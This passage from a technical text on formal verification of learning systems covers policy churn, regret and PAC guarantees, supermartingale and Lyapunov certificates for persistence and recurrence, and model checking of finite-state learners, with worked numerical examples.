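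These arguments assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. In a neural network, one update can change the values in many states. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this for DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari video games. A single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. A variant of the algorithm that widens the gaps between actions substantially reduced these changes, as the Δ/2 rule would suggest. Since performance can stabilise while the policy keeps changing, a specification for such a learner may have to describe its performance rather than its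 policy.

### Why low regret does not give stabilisation

Many theorems about online learners concern regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per step tends to zero or below. If some fixed decision has no loss at all, the learner's average loss also tends to zero. This does not guarantee stabilisation, as a simple counterexample in *Online Optimisation for Online Learning and Control* (Calliess, 2019) shows. Let the loss be 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 1/t² at every other step t. By step 1,024 there have been 11 losses of 1, and the average loss is about 0.011. By step 1,048,576 there have been 21, and the average is about 0.00002. But the loss keeps returning to 1, so ◇□(loss ≤ ½) is false.

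Calliess proves that if the average loss tends to zero, the losses have a property between recurrence and persistence, which he calls convergence with increasing permanence. For every ε > 0 and every length D, there is a stretch of D consecutive steps with losses of at most ε after any given step. Otherwise every stretch of D steps from some point on would contain a loss above ε, and the average could not fall much below ε/D. This property can be enough in practice, for example when a learning controller only needs to bring a machine into a region from which a fixed controller can take over.

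For some learners, low regret rules out a stable choice. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) shows that average expected regret can tend to zero in every two-option bandit only if the learner almost surely tries each option infinitely often. If bad luck can make a learner stop trying an option forever, then in a bandit where that option is the better one, the learner has a positive chance of choosing the worse option forever.

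Other guarantees in reinforcement learning are also persistence properties, though they go by other names. The error here is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the one the learner uses. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee bounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes whose error exceeds ε. If that number is finite, the error never exceeds ε from some episode on. But the error may stay at ε/2 forever, and Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms deliberately stop learning once they are within ε. Their Uniform-PAC criterion bounds the number of episodes with error above ε for all ε at once, so the error tends to zero with probability at least 1 − δ. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), any Uniform-PAC result also yields a bound on regret that holds with the same probability.

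Uniform-PAC limits the number of bad episodes, but not when they occur. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object that a learner could still choose a terrible policy very late, which would be unacceptable in a clinical trial. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error stays below a stated function F(δ, t) at every step t. If F decreases to zero, it gives a step for every accuracy after which the error stays within that accuracy. For example, if F were 2/√t, the error would be at most 0.1 from step 400 on. In bandits, no algorithm can guarantee a rate faster than about 1/√t on every problem. Algorithms that permanently discard options once the data show them to be worse come close to this rate, but optimistic algorithms, which keep returning to any option that might still be the best, cannot.

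| Guarantee | What it implies about the error |
|---|---|
| Average regret tends to zero | For every ε, □◇(error ≤ ε), for ever longer stretches |
| PAC for one ε | ◇□(error ≤ ε), with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Uniform-PAC | For every ε, ◇□(error ≤ ε), with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Uniform last-iterate | Error at most F(δ, t) at every step t, with probability at least 1 − δ |

### Agents without visible parameters

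A programmer who uses Cursor Tab sees its suggestions but not its weights. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines convergence without referring to particular parameters. The paper's agent has a finite set of internal states, which cover everything it stores, including any weights. One rule computes the next internal state from the current one, the last action and the latest observation. Another rule gives the probability of each action in each internal state.

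Their definition of convergence in behaviour uses the agent's minimal size at time t. This is the smallest number n such that, after any possible history of at least t steps, some agent with n internal states would act identically from then on. An agent that takes action A three times and B forever after needs four states at the start, to count the A's, but only one from the third step on. The minimal size never increases and cannot fall below 1, so it always reaches a limit, called the limiting size. Behaviour has converged once the minimal size reaches this limit.

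By this definition, every such agent's behaviour eventually converges, so the useful information is the limiting size and how long convergence takes. An agent that alternates between A and B forever has a limiting size of 2 and counts as converged, although its actions keep changing. In a bandit, an agent that settles on one fixed set of action probabilities has a limiting size of 1.

For performance, Abel and colleagues define the distortion at time t as the largest difference in expected future performance between two moments, both at time t or later, at which the agent is in the same internal state. Distortion never increases either, and its limit is zero if performance eventually depends only on the agent's internal state. Take an agent with one internal state that always chooses A, in an environment where the reward alternates between 1 and 0. If each later reward counts half as much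 as the one before, the agent's total discounted future reward is 1.33 before a reward of 1 and 0.67 before a reward of 0. Its limiting distortion is therefore 0.67, even though its behaviour never changes. Abel and colleagues prove that behaviour can converge before or after performance does.

The result about bandits, and a similar one for systems with several states, assume a single deadline by which the agent has settled, whatever its history. Ordinary Q-learning is unlikely to meet such a deadline in a noisy environment, because unlucky data can delay settling for any length of time. The paper also leaves open whether a version of Q-learning with finitely many internal states can converge in the classical sense, since it is unclear how such a learner could keep shrinking its step size.

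A companion paper, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023), describes learning as a search through a set of fixed agents, such as all the weight settings of one neural network. The search stops if the learner acts like one of these fixed agents from then on. The basic definition requires this to happen on at least one possible history, much like weak stabilisation, but the paper mentions variants with probability 1 or with approximate equality. It defines continual reinforcement learning as any problem in which the best agents never stop searching. For such a problem, a specification that required the policy to become constant would exclude all the best agents.

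### Stabilisation under an assumption

No useful learner stabilises for all possible data, so a realistic specification has the form

A → ◇□P

where A is an assumption about the environment. For the averaging learner with α = ½, one example is

□(9.5 ≤ x ≤ 10.5) → ◇□(9 ≤ θ ≤ 11)

This holds on every trace. If θ is at distance d from 10, the next distance is at most d/2 + 0.25. If θ starts at 0, its distance from 10 is therefore at most 5.25, 2.88, 1.69, 1.09 and 0.80 after the first five updates, and it stays below 1 from then on. Replacing 10 with μ and requiring the formula to hold for every μ adds the accuracy clause.

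If A is false, the implication A → ◇□P is vacuously true, meaning that it holds whatever the learner does. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) illustrates this with the property "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement", which is true of any system that never produces a request. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) identifies such failed preconditions as a main source of vacuity. On a trace without requests, the property would still hold if any other formula replaced the acknowledgement. This suggests testing a proof of A → ◇□P by replacing ◇□P with a formula that is always false. If the proof still succeeds, A never holds in the model and the original result is vacuous.

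Assumptions about noise can easily produce this error. Suppose a model has independent, normally distributed noise with constant spread, and A is the assumption that no reading is ever more than 0.5 from the mean. Normal noise is unbounded, so some reading almost surely exceeds this limit, making A false. The implication then holds almost surely for every learner, including one whose parameter grows without bound.

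When a specification relies on an assumption that usually holds, a rare violation can leave the system's behaviour unconstrained. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system built for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If more arrive, the assumption is false, and the system could stop serving every plane without violating its specification. Similarly, a single faulty reading of 500 makes □(9.5 ≤ x ≤ 10.5) false for the whole trace, and the formula then permits θ to do anything. The weaker assumption ◇□(9.5 ≤ x ≤ 10.5) avoids this because it allows any finite number of faulty readings. The averaging learner still satisfies the implication under this assumption. A reading of 500 would move θ from 10 to 255, but nine good readings would bring it back to within 1 of the target.

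Removing a finite beginning from a trace doesn't change whether ◇□P holds, which is why the weaker assumption is enough here. For the same reason, ◇□P permits any behaviour before the learner settles. If θ must never reach 255, the specification must include a separate safety property such as □(θ ≤ 20), which this learner would violate.

A system can also satisfy an implication by making its assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win if none of the players gets injured, and then injures one. Suppose the specification requires the gearbox's values to converge if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. A gearbox that stops experimenting makes the condition false, and so satisfies the specification without learning anything. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) excludes such assumptions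 by requiring that the environment be able to satisfy A whatever the system does. Whether every action is tried depends on the gearbox, so it should be proved about the learner rather than assumed. The assumption can then be limited to matters outside the gearbox's control, such as slopes and sensor errors.

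## Proving stabilisation with a decreasing function

One way to prove that a system settles is to find a function of its state that cannot fall below zero and keeps decreasing until the system has settled. Control theorists call this a Lyapunov function and often base it on the system's energy. Computer scientists use a similar function, called a ranking function, to prove that programs terminate. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) presents both as cases of one method, in which a proof rule lists conditions on a function and any function that meets them proves the property.

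### A gain that rises to a limit

The method is easiest to follow without noise. Consider a machine whose deviation x from its target grows at rate a when nothing corrects it. Time is continuous here, and a prime marks a rate of change. The controller applies a correction u = −kx, and the learning rule raises the gain k whenever x is not zero:

- x′ = ax + u = (a − k)x
- k′ = x²

The learner has no access to a. To prove that k settles, choose any number k* greater than a and let

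V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/2

The rate of change of V is x·x′ + (k − k*)·k′, which equals (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x². The terms containing k cancel and the rest is never positive, so V never increases. If V starts at V₀, then k stays within √(2V₀) of k*. Since k′ = x² is never negative, k never falls, and because it is bounded, it converges to a limit. The integral of x² over all time equals the total rise in k, which is finite. Because x also cannot change abruptly, it must tend to zero.

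The number k* appears only in the proof and not in the learning rule, so one proof covers every value of a. Setting k* = a makes V constant, so the point (x, k) moves along a circle centred on (0, a), which gives the limit of k. If a = 1 and the system starts from x = 1 and k = 0, the circle has radius √2. The deviation first grows to 1.41 and then dies away, while k rises towards 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. From x = 10 and k = 0, k would approach 11.05. Since the limit depends on the starting state, the specification needs an unknown value r.

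The proof applies only in continuous time and without disturbances. The earlier version of this rule, which updates k in separate steps, fails from x = 10, and a constant disturbance makes k rise forever.

### The averaging learner with a constant step size

Now take the averaging learner with α = 0.1. Let e = θ − μ be its error and w the noise in the latest reading, so that the reading is μ + w. Then

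next e = 0.9e + 0.1w

Suppose first that the noise is never larger than 1 in either direction and that the error e starts at 10. Let V = max(|e| − 1, 0). The next error is at most 0.9|e| + 0.1 in size, so V shrinks by at least 10% at every step, whatever the readings are. V starts at 9, so after n steps it is at most 9·0.9ⁿ, which is below 0.1 from step 43 on. From then on, the error stays within 1.1 on every trace, which proves persistence with a deadline of 43 steps.

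This assumption alone is not enough to prove a band smaller than 1. If the noise were +1 at every step, e would tend to 1, because a constant sensor bias affects θ in the same way as a higher mean.

Now suppose the noise is independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the error has variance v at one step, it has variance 0.81v + 0.01 at the next. The variance tends to 0.01/0.19 ≈ 0.053, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.23. The error is usually much smaller than in the worst case above, but persistence fails for every band, however wide. If the error is between −b and b, a single reading with w > 19b pushes it above b. The probability of such a reading may be tiny, but it is positive and the same at every step, so almost surely such readings occur infinitely often. Hence ◇□(|e| ≤ b) has probability 0.

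In the long run, the error is outside the band of 1.1 on about one step in 600,000. With an update every five minutes, that is about one step every six years on average. A user who can accept this needs a specification with a time limit. For example, once the error has reached its long-run distribution, the chance that it leaves the band within the next 10,000 steps is at most 1.6%. Shrinking the step size over time can restore persistence, but it makes the rule adapt more slowly.

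### Proof rules for noisy systems

In a noisy system, V may rise at some steps even if it falls on average, so the rules of Chakarov and colleagues restrict its expected next value. A random quantity is a supermartingale if its expected next value never exceeds its present value. T is the region where the system should settle. The constants ε and c are positive, α is between 0 and 1, and H can be any fixed number.

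| Condition | Persistence, geometric rule | Persistence, additive rule | Recurrence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| V everywhere | at least 0 | at least 0 | at least 0 |
| V outside T | at least ε | at least ε | at least ε |
| Expected next V, from outside T | at most αV | at most V − c | at most V − c |
| Expected next V, from inside T | at most V | at most V | at most V + H |

If a function V meets the four conditions in a column, then ◇□T or □◇T holds almost surely.

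The first condition gives V a lower bound. Chakarov and colleagues show why this is needed with a system that keeps x with probability 2/3 and changes its sign with probability 1/3. The function V = x has expected next value x/3, as the geometric rule requires, but it takes negative values, and a run that starts at 2 jumps between 2 and −2 forever. The second condition separates T from the rest of the state space, so that V cannot approach zero while the system is outside T.

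The third and fourth conditions together limit the time spent outside T. Under the additive rule, V never rises on average, and each step outside T lowers it by at least c on average. Since V starts at V₀ and cannot go below zero, the expected number of steps outside T is at most V₀/c. The number of such steps is therefore almost surely finite, so the system almost surely stays in T from some step on. The same argument covers the geometric rule, because V is at least ε outside T and so falls by at least (1 − α)ε on average at each step there.

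For the averaging learner with bounded noise, V = max(|e| − 1, 0) meets the geometric conditions with α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, where T is the band |e| ≤ 1.1. Outside T, V falls by at least 0.01 per step on average, so the general argument gives a bound of 9/0.01 = 900 steps outside T. The direct calculation gave 43, which shows that a certificate can prove that a learner settles but estimate the time poorly.

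The random walk that replaces x with x² or 2x − x² needs a proof of this kind because some of its traces never settle. Chakarov and colleagues use V = x(1 − x), which is small near both ends. The expected change in V in one step is exactly −V². Between 0.05 and 0.95, V is above 0.0475, so V falls by at least about 0.00226 per step on average. A walk that starts at 0.3, where V = 0.21, therefore spends at most about 93 steps on average in that range.

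Persistence can hold even when the noise is unbounded. In another of their examples, the next state is 0.1(1 + w)x, with w normally distributed with variance 1. The expected next value of x² is 0.02x², so x almost surely enters every band around zero and stays there. The noise is multiplied by x, so it fades as x approaches the target. For the averaging learner with a constant step size, the noise is as strong at the target as anywhere else.

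That learner still satisfies the recurrence rule. With V = e² and normal noise, the expected next value of V is 0.81e² + 0.01. On average, V falls by at least 0.0071 outside the band |e| ≤ 0.3 and rises by at most 0.01 inside it. The error therefore almost surely returns to the band infinitely often. After each return, there is a fixed positive chance that the next reading moves the error into any given narrower band, so recurrence holds for every b.

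### The two heated rooms

For the two heated rooms, with temperatures x₁ and x₂, Chakarov and colleagues use V = (x₁ − 18.3)² + (x₂ − 18.8)². They calculate that, with disturbances of at most 0.01, V falls by at least 1% on average outside a small region where x₁ is between 17.8 and 18.7 °C and x₂ is between 18.4 and 19.3 °C. The geometric rule then implies persistence in this region, which is well inside the comfortable range.

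This proof has a small gap, because the condition inside T fails when the temperatures are exactly 18.3 and 18.8. V is 0 there, and any disturbance raises it, by at least 0.00006 on average. Replacing V with max(V − δ, 0) for a small δ, much as in the proof for the averaging learner, may close the gap.

With normal disturbances of standard deviation 0.25, V can rise by up to 0.25 on average near the target, so the authors use the recurrence rule instead. They find that V falls by at least 0.00006 on average outside a larger region, which spans 16.9 to 19.6 °C for one room and 17.3 to 20.2 °C for the other. This is enough to prove recurrence but gives a very weak bound on the return time. If one room is 2 degrees too warm, V is 4, and the bound guarantees only that both temperatures return to the region within about 67,000 steps on average. The authors check the conditions only between 6 and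 33 °C, but normal disturbances almost surely push the temperatures out of that range eventually, so a full proof would have to cover all temperatures.

### Why falling on average is not enough

A ranking supermartingale falls by at least a fixed amount on average at every step until the system reaches its target. Finding one proves that a program almost surely terminates. Chakarov and colleagues use a process they call Moonwalk to show that such a quantity can go on falling on average forever without eventually staying low.

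The state is 0 or a negative whole number. From 0 it moves to −1. From −n it jumps back to 0 with probability 1/(2(n + 1)) and otherwise moves down by 1. A jump ends n + 1 higher than a step down, so the chance of a jump adds (n + 1)/(2(n + 1)) = ½ to the average change, and the state falls by 1 − ½ = ½ on average. Yet the chance of getting from −1 to −100 without a jump is only about 11%, and the chance of getting to −10,000 is about 1%. Since this chance tends to zero, the state almost surely returns to 0 infinitely often, and ◇□(x ≤ −1) has probability 0.

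The persistence rules in the table exclude V = x here because x has no lower limit. Chakarov and colleagues also give a rule that doesn't need a lower limit but requires that no single step change V by more than some constant. If V also falls by at least c on average everywhere, then for every level K, V almost surely drops below K eventually and stays there.

This second rule is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the jump probability is 1/(2(n + 1)²). From −1, the chance of never jumping again is about 72%, so almost surely there are only finitely many jumps and persistence holds. The jumps can still be of any size, so the rule without a floor does not apply to V = x. The additive rule works if V is the expected number of visits to 0 from the current step onward. A learner that returns to its factory settings after each fault is similar, in that whether it settles depends on how quickly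 the faults become rarer.

### Certificates for specifications with assumptions

Persistence usually depends on an assumption, for example that only finitely many readings are faulty. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced a certificate for such cases, the Streett supermartingale. For two sets of states, A and B, it proves that almost surely the system visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. This condition expresses ◇□P when A contains the states where P is false and B is empty. It expresses □◇P when A contains all states and B contains those where P is true. Any formula of linear temporal logic, which is built from operators such as □ and ◇, reduces to finitely many such pairs once the state includes an automaton that tracks progress through the formula.

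The function V must again be at least 0. In A but outside B, it must fall by at least ε on average. In B it may rise by up to M on average, and elsewhere it must not rise on average. Since V cannot fall below 0 and only visits to B can raise it on average, infinitely many visits to A require infinitely many visits to B. The formal proof uses a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund.

The averaging learner with α = ½ and a target of 10 gives a simple example. The specification is

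◇□(9.5 ≤ x ≤ 10.5) → ◇□(9 ≤ θ ≤ 11)

where x is the reading. It holds if θ is outside its band only finitely often or readings are faulty infinitely often. So A contains the states with θ outside 9 to 11, and B those whose current reading is outside 9.5 to 10.5. Take V = max(|θ − 10| − 0.5, 0). After a good reading, V is at most half its previous value, so it falls by at least 0.25 whenever θ is outside the band. If all readings lie between 0 and 500, a faulty one raises V by at most 245. All the conditions hold, with ε = 0.25 and M = 245, and the proof needs no probabilities for the faults.

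Abate and colleagues also show how to combine settling with safety. In their example, the next state is 0.5x + w, with w evenly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, and x starts at 100. The error of the averaging learner follows the same formula if α = ½ and its readings are within 0.2 of the mean. The specification is that x must settle between −1 and 1 without dropping below −1. The proof uses a supporting invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves, to show that x is always at least −0.2. It uses the function V = x + 1, set to 0 once x has entered the range from −1 to 1, to show that x reaches this range. As long as x is at least 1, V falls by x/2 on average, which is at least 0.5.

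### Probabilities below 1

Some learners settle on the right value only with a certain probability. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) extends the method to such cases by adding a second function, V₀. The extension uses a region I in which the property almost surely holds for every run that never leaves it. V₀ must be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 outside I, and it must not increase on average inside I. The probability of ever leaving I is then at most the starting value of V₀, so the property holds with probability at least 1 minus that value.

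The earlier walk between 0 and 1 starts at 0.3 and settles at 0.95 or above with probability 0.3. Let I be the states above 0.01 and let V₀ = (1 − x)/0.99. The average of x does not change, so the average of V₀ stays at its starting value, 0.7/0.99 ≈ 0.707. Since V₀ is at least 1 outside I, the walk leaves I with probability at most 0.707. A walk that never leaves I cannot settle near 0, so it almost surely settles near 1. The probability of settling near 1 is therefore at least 0.293, and a cut-off lower than 0.01 brings this bound closer to 0.3.

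The same improvement appears in the paper's gambling example, where the gambler wins $1 with probability 0.51, loses $1 otherwise, and stops at $0. A gambler who starts with $10 is ruined with probability 0.67. The region from $0 to $49 gives a lower bound of 0.62, and extending it to $99 raises the bound to 0.66. The authors show that for any property unaffected by adding or removing a finite beginning, including persistence and recurrence, some region gives a bound as close to the true probability as desired. In a finite system, some region gives the exact probability.

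### Which stabilising systems have a certificate?

A proof rule is complete if every system with the property has a function that meets the rule's conditions. In *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, Kura and Unno (2025) show that Streett supermartingales are not complete even for simple programs without randomness. Their program sets m to n, counts m down to zero, increases n by one and starts again. It returns to its outer loop infinitely often, but each countdown is longer than the last, so V would have to increase by more each time, and no fixed M is large enough.

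Their generalised Streett supermartingale removes the limit on how much the function can rise in B. For the averaging learner, this allows faulty readings of any finite size. Kura and Unno prove that such a certificate exists exactly when the expected number of visits to A before the system next reaches B is finite from every starting state. For persistence, B is empty, so the expected number of steps outside the band must be finite. That number, as a function of the starting state, is a certificate.

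Persistence can hold even when this expectation is infinite, as with the expected wait for a first debt in the casino that lends without limit. Kura and Unno give two stronger kinds of certificate. The first assigns each state a probability distribution instead of a number. It is complete, but they know of no algorithm that searches for it. The second uses several functions in order of priority, and when one falls, those after it may rise. Suppose a process jumps from 0 to 2, 4, 8, … with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, … and then counts down to 1. The expected countdown from 0 is infinite, so no single function works. A pair of functions does work, with values (1, 0) at 0 and (0, x − 1) at every other x. The jump lowers the first number, and the countdown lowers the second. This second kind of certificate suits automatic search but is incomplete. For instance, it cannot prove that a fair random walk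 on the whole numbers keeps returning to 0.

Abate and Ichtchenko found the first rules that use ordinary real-valued functions and are complete for all such properties when the system has countably many states, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. For persistence in a band, one looks for a region J inside the band with two properties:

- From every state in J, the chance of ever leaving the band is at most 1 − γ, for some fixed γ > 0.
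- From every state that matters, the system almost surely reaches J at some later step.

Each time the system visits J, it then has a probability of at least γ of never leaving the band again. Therefore, it almost surely visits J and later leaves the band only finitely many times.

In the casino, J is the set of all debts. With ε = 0.2, a gambler in debt has at most a 67% chance of ever becoming solvent again, and this probability as a function of the debt certifies the first property. For the second, let W be the gambler's wealth plus 1 while solvent and 0 while in debt. The coin is fair for solvent gamblers, so W does not change on average, but it falls by 1 with probability ½ at every toss. The rule requires that W does not rise on average and that, at every positive value of W, it has at least a stated chance of falling by at least a stated amount. Both the chance and the amount may get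 smaller as W grows, but not as W shrinks. The rule works where earlier real-valued certificates fail because it doesn't require a finite expected waiting time.

### What the complete rules require of a learner

Abate and Ichtchenko's theorems assume that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and not on the time. An averaging learner with step size 1/t violates this, because the same θ and reading lead to different updates at different times. We can fix this by adding t to the state, as we did earlier with the gain, and increasing it by 1 at each step. The certificate can then depend on both θ and t.

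The probabilities of the possible next states must also be known. They are not known in a model where the environment can choose any reading between 8 and 12, and Abate and Ichtchenko leave systems with such choices to future work. The direct proof for bounded noise does not need these probabilities because its function decreases for every permitted reading.

Real-valued parameters are a further obstacle because even the real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable. The argument about J still holds for them, and a suitable J exists whenever the learner almost surely stabilises, but we lack a complete rule for proving that the system almost surely reaches J. Such a learner could therefore stabilise without having a certificate of the required form. The sufficient rules still hold, and the averaging learner's certificates above work with real numbers.

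### Searching for certificates

Most search methods start from a template, a formula for V with unknown coefficients. For the averaging learner with normal noise, one could try V = p·e² and require it to fall by at least 1 on average outside the band |e| ≤ 0.3. The average fall is smallest at the edge of the band, so the infinitely many conditions reduce to p(0.19·0.09 − 0.01) ≥ 1, which holds for any p ≥ 141.

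Larger templates need a systematic way to make this reduction. Chakarov and colleagues require both V and the amount by which it falls to be sums of squares of polynomials, so neither can be negative. Standard optimisation software can then find the coefficients, which took under 10 seconds for each of their examples. The system must also be described by polynomials, so they replaced the cosines in their model of a spoked wheel rolling down an uneven slope with quadratic approximations. Their proof for the wheel therefore applies only to the approximate model.

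For linear templates, Abate and colleagues' 2024 paper uses Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, linear inequalities with a common solution imply another linear inequality exactly when one can derive it by multiplying them by non-negative numbers, adding the results and, if necessary, loosening the final bound. For example, x ≤ 10 implies 2x ≤ 25, because doubling it gives 2x ≤ 20. Finding V then means finding coefficients and multipliers. If the controller and a supporting invariant are known, this is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. If the solver must find these as well, the equations become nonlinear and harder to solve. For one temperature controller, supplying the invariant in advance cut the time from 28.6 to 4.6 seconds.

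Kura and Unno's tool finds their prioritised certificates one function at a time. It solved all eight test problems in 0.8 to 12 seconds each. The templates were linear, and the authors supplied the invariants by hand.

Abate describes another approach that uses a neural network as the certificate. Training adjusts the network until it meets the conditions on sampled states. A solver then searches the full model of the system for a state that violates them, and if it finds one, training resumes. The proof relies on the solver's final check, so it is valid even though the network was trained on samples.

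A failed search for V does not show that a learner is unstable, since a different template or a larger network might have worked. The published examples are small, mostly random walks and heating systems with one or two variables. Even writing down the expected next value of V would be infeasible for a recommender whose state includes billions of parameters and the behaviour of its users.

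## Model checking a learner with finitely many states

If a learner and its environment have only finitely many states, a program called a model checker can determine whether the learner stabilises by exploring all of them. If the learner can fail to stabilise, the checker also outputs a trace of a run in which this happens, so engineers can see what went wrong.

### Searching for a loop

◇□P fails on a trace exactly when P is false infinitely often. In a finite system, some state that violates P must then occur twice, and the part of the trace between the two occurrences is a loop. Conversely, if the system can reach a loop that contains a violating state, it can repeat that loop forever. So the checker searches for a reachable loop containing a violating state. If there is none, ◇□P holds on every trace.

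*Variations on Multi-Core Nested Depth-First Search* (2011) covers a standard way to find such loops. An outer search explores the system's reachable states. For each violating state, an inner search tests whether the system can return to it. For other temporal formulas, the checker first builds an automaton that recognises violating traces, pairs the automaton's state with the system's, and looks for a loop through an accepting state.

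A method called k-liveness counts how many times P is false. In a finite system, ◇□P holds exactly when there is a number K such that P is false at most K times on any trace. The checker adds a counter to the state and increases K until it can prove that the counter never exceeds K. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) applies this method to the logic that controls train routes.

### A threshold with 64 states

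Consider an alarm whose threshold k is a whole number from 0 to 7. The correct threshold is a hidden level h in the same range. Each observation reveals whether h is above, below or equal to k, and the learner moves k one step towards h. The pairs (k, h) give 8·8 = 64 states, and the specification is ◇□(k = h).

If h is fixed, each observation moves k one step closer to h until they are equal. They start at most 7 apart, so k reaches h within seven observations and stays there. The only loops are self-loops at the eight states where k = h. k-liveness would succeed with K = 7.

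Now suppose that h flips between 3 and 4 at every step, at the same moment as k moves. From k = 3 and h = 4, the threshold rises to 4 while h drops to 3. Then the threshold drops to 3 while h rises to 4:

(3, 4) → (4, 3) → (3, 4) → …

Both states violate k = h, so this loop refutes the property. The system reaches it from every starting threshold, for example by the route (0, 3), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 4). A weaker specification, ◇□(|k − h| ≤ 1), holds.

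In a more general model, h may jump to any level at any step, and an observation may fail to arrive, in which case k stays where it is. The model still has 64 states, but the specification now needs assumptions about the environment:

◇□(next h = h) and □◇(an observation arrives) → ◇□(k = h)

The first assumption means that h changes only finitely often, and the second that observations keep coming. Only a loop that satisfies both can refute the property. On such a loop, h never changes and at least one observation arrives. If k differs from h, that observation moves k closer to h and nothing moves it away again, so the system cannot return to where it started and the loop cannot exist.

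| Assumptions | Does ◇□(k = h) hold? | Loop that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations keep coming | no | (3, 4) → (4, 3) → (3, 4) |
| h changes finitely often | no | (0, 7) → (0, 7), with no observations |
| Both | yes | none |

This result has no deadline, because the last change in h can come arbitrarily late. After that change, seven observations are enough.

### Random systems

When transitions have probabilities, a loop no longer refutes an almost-sure property, since the system may leave the loop with probability 1. The checker instead looks for bottom components, which are sets of states that the system can never leave and in which every state can reach every other. *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) states the theorem that a finite random system almost surely enters a bottom component and then visits each of its states infinitely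 often. So ◇□P holds almost surely exactly when P is true in every state of every reachable bottom component. The result depends on which transitions are possible, but not on how likely they are.

Suppose that h stays at 4 and the alarm's sensor errs 10% of the time. An error moves k one step the wrong way or, if k is already 4, one step up or down with equal probability. At 0 and 7, an error leaves k unchanged. All eight thresholds then form a single bottom component. In the long run k equals h on about 89% of steps, but ◇□(k = h) has probability 0. If the sensor never errs while k = h, the only bottom component is (4, 4) and the threshold almost surely settles.

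If P holds throughout only some of the bottom components, the probability of ◇□P is the probability that the system ends up in one of them, which the checker finds by solving linear equations. If the environment also makes choices, the checker must examine end components, which *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes as sets of states in which the system can remain forever. ◇□P holds almost surely, whatever the environment chooses, if no reachable end component contains a state that violates P.

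*SMCL* (Qu, Smyrnakis and Veres, 2016) presents a model checker of this kind for learners that play games with each other. One of its learning rules, fictitious play, counts how often the other player has chosen each option and picks the best reply to those frequencies. In the paper's example, two players score 1 each if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Player 1 starts with weights of 0.511 and 0.489 for the other's options 1 and 2, and player 2 starts with the reverse, so player 1 chooses option 1 and player 2 chooses option 2. Each then adds 1 to the weight of the option it just saw, which reverses both preferences, so next they choose 2 and 1. They swap like this forever and never match.

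The first choice in this example is partly random, and the players enter the cycle with probability 0.82. Their estimates of each other's frequencies converge to one half, so checking a specification about the estimates alone would not reveal the failure. Because the weights grow forever, the exact model has infinitely many states. Qu and colleagues make it finite by merging states that lead to the same behaviour.

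### Adaptive transition systems

The threshold learner stores a single guess. In *Formal Methods for Adaptive Control of Dynamical Systems*, Sadraddini and Belta (2017) design controllers for a machine whose parameters are constant but unknown. The controller stores every parameter value consistent with the transitions so far. After each step, it removes the values under which the latest transition would have been impossible. Each state of an adaptive transition system consists of a machine state and a set of remaining values.

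The set of candidate values can only shrink, because a value ruled out by one transition stays ruled out. The true value is never removed, so a set that starts with n candidates changes at most n − 1 times and therefore stabilises on every trace. Several candidates may remain if the machine never reaches a state where they would behave differently.

In the first case study, a robot moves on a grid of 150 cells. It must visit two targets infinitely often and never enter an unsafe cell. In one region, a drift pushes the robot left or right by up to two cells per step, and its direction and strength are initially unknown. A controller that does not learn about the drift cannot meet the specification, because the drift might carry the robot into an unsafe cell before it has crossed the region. The method finds a controller that sends the robot into the region to measure the drift, brings it back,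 and then plans a route.

The number of sets can make the model large. A machine with m states and n candidate values can have up to m(2ⁿ − 1) pairs. For the robot, with five possible drifts, this bound is 4,650 pairs. The second case study divides the ranges of its three real-valued parameters into 16 cells and the machine state into 10 intervals. The bound is then 655,350 pairs, of which the system can reach 14,146. Building this model took about two and a half minutes. With 32 cells, the bound would be about 43 billion pairs.

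A similar question arises for random systems when the controller knows several possible models but not which one is true. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) gives an algorithm that decides whether some controller almost surely achieves ◇□P in all of them. The algorithm uses memory polynomial in the size of the problem, although the controller may need memory exponential in the number of models. The result depends on the true model staying the same, so that the set of candidates again only shrinks. No algorithm can decide the question for general systems with a hidden state that can change.

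### State explosion and rounding

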